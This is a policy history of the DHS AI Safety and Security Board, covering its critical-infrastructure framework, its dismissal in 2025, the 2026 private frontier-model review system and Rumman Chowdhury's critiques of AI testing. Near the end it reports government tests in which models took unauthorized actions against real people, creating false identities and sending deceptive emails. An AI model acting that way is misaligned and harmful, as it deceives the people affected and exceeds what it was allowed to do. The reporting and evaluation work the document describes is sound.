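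The European Union chose binding rules in its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. AI systems that help run critical infrastructure must meet strict obligations before they can go on the market, including risk assessment, traceable results and human oversight. Morrison Foerster saw an advantage in each approach. Companies have to obey the European law, but must first work out what its general requirements mean in practice. The DHS recommendations were voluntary, but they were more concrete and companies could apply them immediately.

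The obvious weakness of the recommendations is that the companies that would have to spend the most to comply are the most likely to ignore them. Some of the wording also gave developers room to avoid complying. DHS recommended that they label AI-generated content where "technically feasible and commercially reasonable", and developers would largely decide for themselves what was commercially reasonable.

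Mayorkas also argued that if enough companies adopted the framework, it could "ward off precipitous regulation". Defense One reported that he was worried about laws that would not keep up with business or support American innovation. Critics of the board's membership could have used this argument against him, because avoiding such laws would have suited the companies on the board, which had helped to write the alternative. The argument also fits poorly with the Andreessen Horowitz investors' complaint that large AI companies wanted regulation in order to hold back their competitors.

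The framework supported regulation more than Mayorkas did on the call. In a passage quoted by Federal News Network, DHS wrote that laws and regulations should "protect individuals' fundamental rights" and clarify how to report incidents. It also wrote that public bodies should not fund discriminatory technologies. Mayorkas may have objected only to hasty laws, but he did not say how long Congress should wait to see whether voluntary adoption had worked.

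The early reception was mostly favorable or neutral. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, encouraged members that used AI or were considering it to review the framework. This is not evidence that any of them changed how they bought or tested AI. In *New Framework to Address AI Implementation in Critical Infrastructure*, a summary on a University of Hawaii site, Silva (2024) noted concerns that the framework could change.

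Donald Trump had won the presidential election nine days before the release and had promised to repeal Executive Order 14110. Mayorkas said he hoped the board would continue under the new administration, and predicted that the framework "will endure" in any case. He was relying on the board's members to adopt it and to persuade others in their industries to do the same.

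## How the board ended and who advises the government now, 2025 and 2026

Mayorkas had hoped the board would continue under Donald Trump, but it lost all its members on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. Benjamine Huffman, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, ended all current memberships of the department's advisory committees with immediate effect, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. Chowdhury had served just under nine months of a two-year term. Trump separately revoked Executive Order 14110 that day, so DHS was no longer required to have such a board.

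The board had no members when DHS abolished it and seven other committees on 7 March. The department announced the terminations in its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), dated 10 March and published on 13 March.

DHS acted under Executive Order 14217, which Trump had issued in February to identify "unnecessary" government bodies. It also cited 6 U.S.C. 451, the section of the Homeland Security Act that Mayorkas had used to create the board, and FACA, from which Mayorkas had exempted the board. DHS ended all eight committees in a single sentence without matching laws to committees, and FACA probably applied to some of the others, so the citation is not evidence that the board ever came under FACA's rules on open meetings.

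### The department's reasons

In his January memo, Huffman said the reasons were "eliminating the misuse of resources" and putting national security first. In a harsher statement, quoted in Kowatek's *Trump admin fires security board investigating Chinese hack of large ISPs* (a repost of an Ars Technica article), DHS said it would no longer tolerate committees that "push agendas" against its national security mission, the President's agenda or Americans' constitutional rights. In March, the department added only that ending the eight committees was in its "best interest".

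DHS gave these reasons for every committee and did not say what the AI board had wasted or which agenda it had pushed. The savings were probably small. David Michaels, a former head of the federal workplace safety agency, told Bloomberg Law that such committees' advice is "virtually free" because members typically get $200 a day or only their travel costs.

The board was also one of many advisory bodies that the administration ended in 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*, the administration eliminated about 160 advisory committees across the government that year, compared with an average of 39 a year since 1997. Almost a third were eliminated against the recommendation of the agencies they advised. Bloomberg Law counted only three formal terminations at DHS, perhaps because its database left out exempt bodies such as the AI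 board. DHS may therefore have ended the board without judging its work, although Trump's revocation of the order behind it shows that he also objected to Biden's AI policy.

### Objections to the dismissals

Most critics worried about a different body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks. It was examining how Salt Typhoon, a China-backed group, had broken into nine American telecommunications companies. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, feared that Trump would fill it with "loyalists" and delay the investigation, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Barnabi reported in *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump* that senators later asked DHS to restore the review board.

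Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, objected to the dismissals as a whole. In a letter of 29 January, which he alone signed, he told the new Secretary, Kristi Noem, that every president has a right to his own advisers but that dismissing everyone without replacements was "brash and shortsighted". He asked her to reinstate the members or quickly appoint qualified successors.

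Peters mentioned the AI board only in an attached list of active committees. His clearest examples were bodies that Congress had required by law, including one on navigation in the Great Lakes and one on school safety. The school safety board included parents of children killed in school shootings and had first met only in October, as Blad (2025) reported in Education Week. Congress had never required the AI board, so the argument based on legal requirements does not apply to it. Peters also warned more broadly that the dismissals would benefit China, Russia and Iran. That warning could apply to a board concerned with attacks on infrastructure, but he did not link it to the AI board.

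Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, had worked with two DHS committees, one on science and technology and one on data privacy, that the department later abolished in March. In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), he predicted that the purge would produce committees that told DHS what Trump wanted to hear. He recalled a meeting at which a proposal had support until he asked whether it was unconstitutional. Another member, who had a law degree, confirmed that it was, and the committee dropped it.

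Bellovin did not mention the AI board either, and his main worry was also the Cyber Safety Review Board. He was recalling committees that had to follow FACA, so his recollections offer little evidence of how well the exempt AI board worked. His general point still applies, because outsiders are more useful when they can tell a department it is wrong. Members of the AI board did something like this in May 2024, when they warned Mayorkas about bias in the department's own use of AI.

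Annie Fixler of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute, told Cybersecurity Dive that changing members is fairly standard when a new administration arrives. This is a reasonable defense of the January memo, but it does not explain why DHS then abolished the board while appointing new members to its general advisory council.

A future Secretary could probably revive the board fairly easily. Glen Staszewski, a law professor, told Bloomberg Law that rebuilding the abolished committees would take "lots of time and effort" because of FACA's requirements for new ones. But an exempt board avoids most of those requirements, and Mayorkas set up the original in under six months.

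### The framework after the board

DHS did not mention the November 2024 framework when it abolished the board, and there is no sign that it has formally withdrawn it. The framework consisted of voluntary recommendations, so there was little to withdraw. There is also no sign that DHS has made the revisions Mayorkas had promised or encouraged anyone to follow the framework.

A power company can still use the framework to decide which checks to demand from an AI supplier. Nobody had to report using it, so its use is hard to measure. After January 2025, the board's members no longer had an official role in which to promote it. Nobody seems to have canceled the framework, but that is the only sense in which his prediction that it "will endure" has come true.

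### The new advisers

No body appears to have taken over the board's task of advising on AI in critical infrastructure. DHS refilled its general advisory council, whose new members included former New York mayor Rudy Giuliani and a chainsaw artist who founded Bikers for Trump, according to Bloomberg Law. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen lost his seat in the January purge and got it back. Two investors at his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had complained in 2024 that the AI board favored large companies.

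Andreessen also joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advises the White House on science in general. Trump named its members in March 2026. Ars Technica's *Trump staffs science and technology panel with non-scientists* (2026) noted that almost none were scientists and that nine seats were still empty. The members included Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD, who had both served on the DHS board, as well as Mark Zuckerberg, Sergey Brin of Google, Larry Ellison of Oracle and several investors. Ars Technica named nobody from a civil rights group or an organization like Humane Intelligence. Critics who had called the DHS board too close to the industry would presumably object more strongly to this council.

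Companies have a more direct role in a new system for testing frontier models, the most advanced AI models. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to develop a voluntary framework for the government to review these models before release. On 4 August the White House discussed the resulting framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

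Nolan's sources described some of its contents. A developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release, preferably in nearly finished form. Officials keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it, and the developer's employees may have limited access during that time. The reviews apply to closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said neither term was clearly defined.

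Open models appear to be outside the system. This could help developers trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles before release. But some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem "government-approved". Smaller labs also worry that officials are settling the rules with a few dominant firms. Joseph Thacker raised a similar concern about the DHS board in 2024.

Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks" companies have to meet. The government's evaluations are also secret, so outsiders would not know if a company had built something dangerous. She added that the public could not see who was helping shape the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes heavy regulation, called the framework a "de facto licensing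 regime" made in private.

The administration's reasons for secrecy must mostly be inferred. Under Trump's June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models to cover, through a process that may be classified. This suggests that officials see the tests as a national security matter. They might reasonably hide exact test questions, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn which abilities the government fears. It is harder to see why they would need to hide the definitions, the list of participants or the rules for handling a model.

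DHS also kept its board's meetings closed, but it published the members' names and the recommendations. Under the 2026 system, someone other than the developer tests the model, which Chowdhury had long asked for. But she had wanted independent organizations to do the testing, and researchers outside government cannot check the results.

### Chowdhury since 2025

In 2025 Chowdhury stepped down as chief executive of Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit she represented on the board, and founded Humane Intelligence PBC, according to the nonprofit's *Our History & Milestones*. The new organization is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Mala Kumar took over the nonprofit as interim executive director, and Aspen Digital's *Mala Kumar* now lists her as executive director. Chowdhury also gave up her post as US Science Envoy while the Trump administration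 was reorganizing that office.

Her new company builds tools that help businesses test and govern their AI systems, so she now has a commercial interest in the independent evaluation she recommends. She still advises the government occasionally. In about April 2026, Chowdhury shared a LinkedIn post that listed her as a member of an expert panel that informed a Government Accountability Office report on AI and privacy. The office audits federal agencies for Congress.

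Chowdhury has apparently spoken about the DHS board once since it ended. On the podcast The Black Hat Files, she recalled serving on the department's "critical infrastructure working group" under the previous administration. She said airline chief executives, governors and mayors there were "very, very concerned" that generative AI might introduce new threats. She did not name the board, but her description fits it, since its members included the head of Delta, the governor of Maryland and the mayor of Seattle. She did not say what she had told the group or whether it had achieved anything. The episode came out in March 2026, but she probably recorded it in late 2025, since she mentioned that Yann LeCun had recently left Meta.

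#### AI testing and science

In February 2026 Chowdhury reportedly said that AI testing was more politics than science. The most likely source is an interview the Hindustan Times published on 19 February, *World lacks rigorous scientific methods to test AI safety* (Dasgupta, 2026), but that exact wording is hard to trace to her. *Testing AI Safety Now* (Parekh, 2026), a blog post about the interview, quotes a plainer statement: "We don't actually have rigorous scientific methods of testing these AI models." This criticizes the methods but does not by itself accuse testers of political motives.

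She came closer to the reported remark in an essay for the South Korean newspaper Herald Business, apparently from 2025, where she wrote that "we borrow the language of science to perform acts of ideological persuasion and policy". She repeated her complaints that models' answers vary and that developers mostly test their own products, and added that most tests examine a model by itself. Asking a chatbot whether it would launch a nuclear weapon reveals little about a real system, which would also have to get past physical barriers and human decisions.

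Her remedy was metrology, the science of measurement. She wanted a separate field to develop methods for AI evaluation because she believed that testing organizations, including her own nonprofit, often invent their methods as they go.

Her weakest complaint is that models' varying answers make results "nearly impossible" to reproduce. Testers can ask a model the same question a thousand times and report how often it fails, and another team can check that rate. Her objection to testing models by themselves is stronger. It matters for infrastructure because utilities need to know how a model behaves when it is connected to their equipment and used by their staff.

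In the Hindustan Times interview, she also dismissed companies' voluntary commitments at international summits as "lovely PR and great optics". She argued that safety measures could not depend on the goodwill of companies or politicians and had to be "something required by law". Dasgupta pointed to the fate of Chowdhury's team at Twitter, which Elon Musk dissolved, and of her work as science envoy. The DHS board is another example, since its recommendations were not binding and Huffman removed all its members with one memo.

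#### Speculative and present harms

Chowdhury remains skeptical of warnings about AI catastrophe. In the Herald Business essay, she called p(doom) a joke, referring to an expert's estimate of the probability that AI will lead to disaster. She thought headlines about AI that "lies" and "manipulates" often came from unrealistic tests that developers ran themselves. On the TechSurge podcast, she urged more attention to harms already visible, such as misinformation and damage to mental health.

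Some evidence from 2026 counts against part of this view. Nolan reported that two models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in tests run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, not by the models' developers. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The actions included creating false identities and sending deceptive emails. But the institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, so Chowdhury could fairly reply that the results do not show how often a model would do this in normal use.

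That spring, she had commented on LinkedIn about an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview. "There's nothing new about Mythos," she wrote, arguing that people had long used AI for online abuse, especially against women, and that the same methods now threatened businesses. Her argument is persuasive about who gets hurt first. But she also described the old methods as "supercharged", and stronger versions of familiar attacks would still matter to the power companies and water plants the board was meant to help protect.
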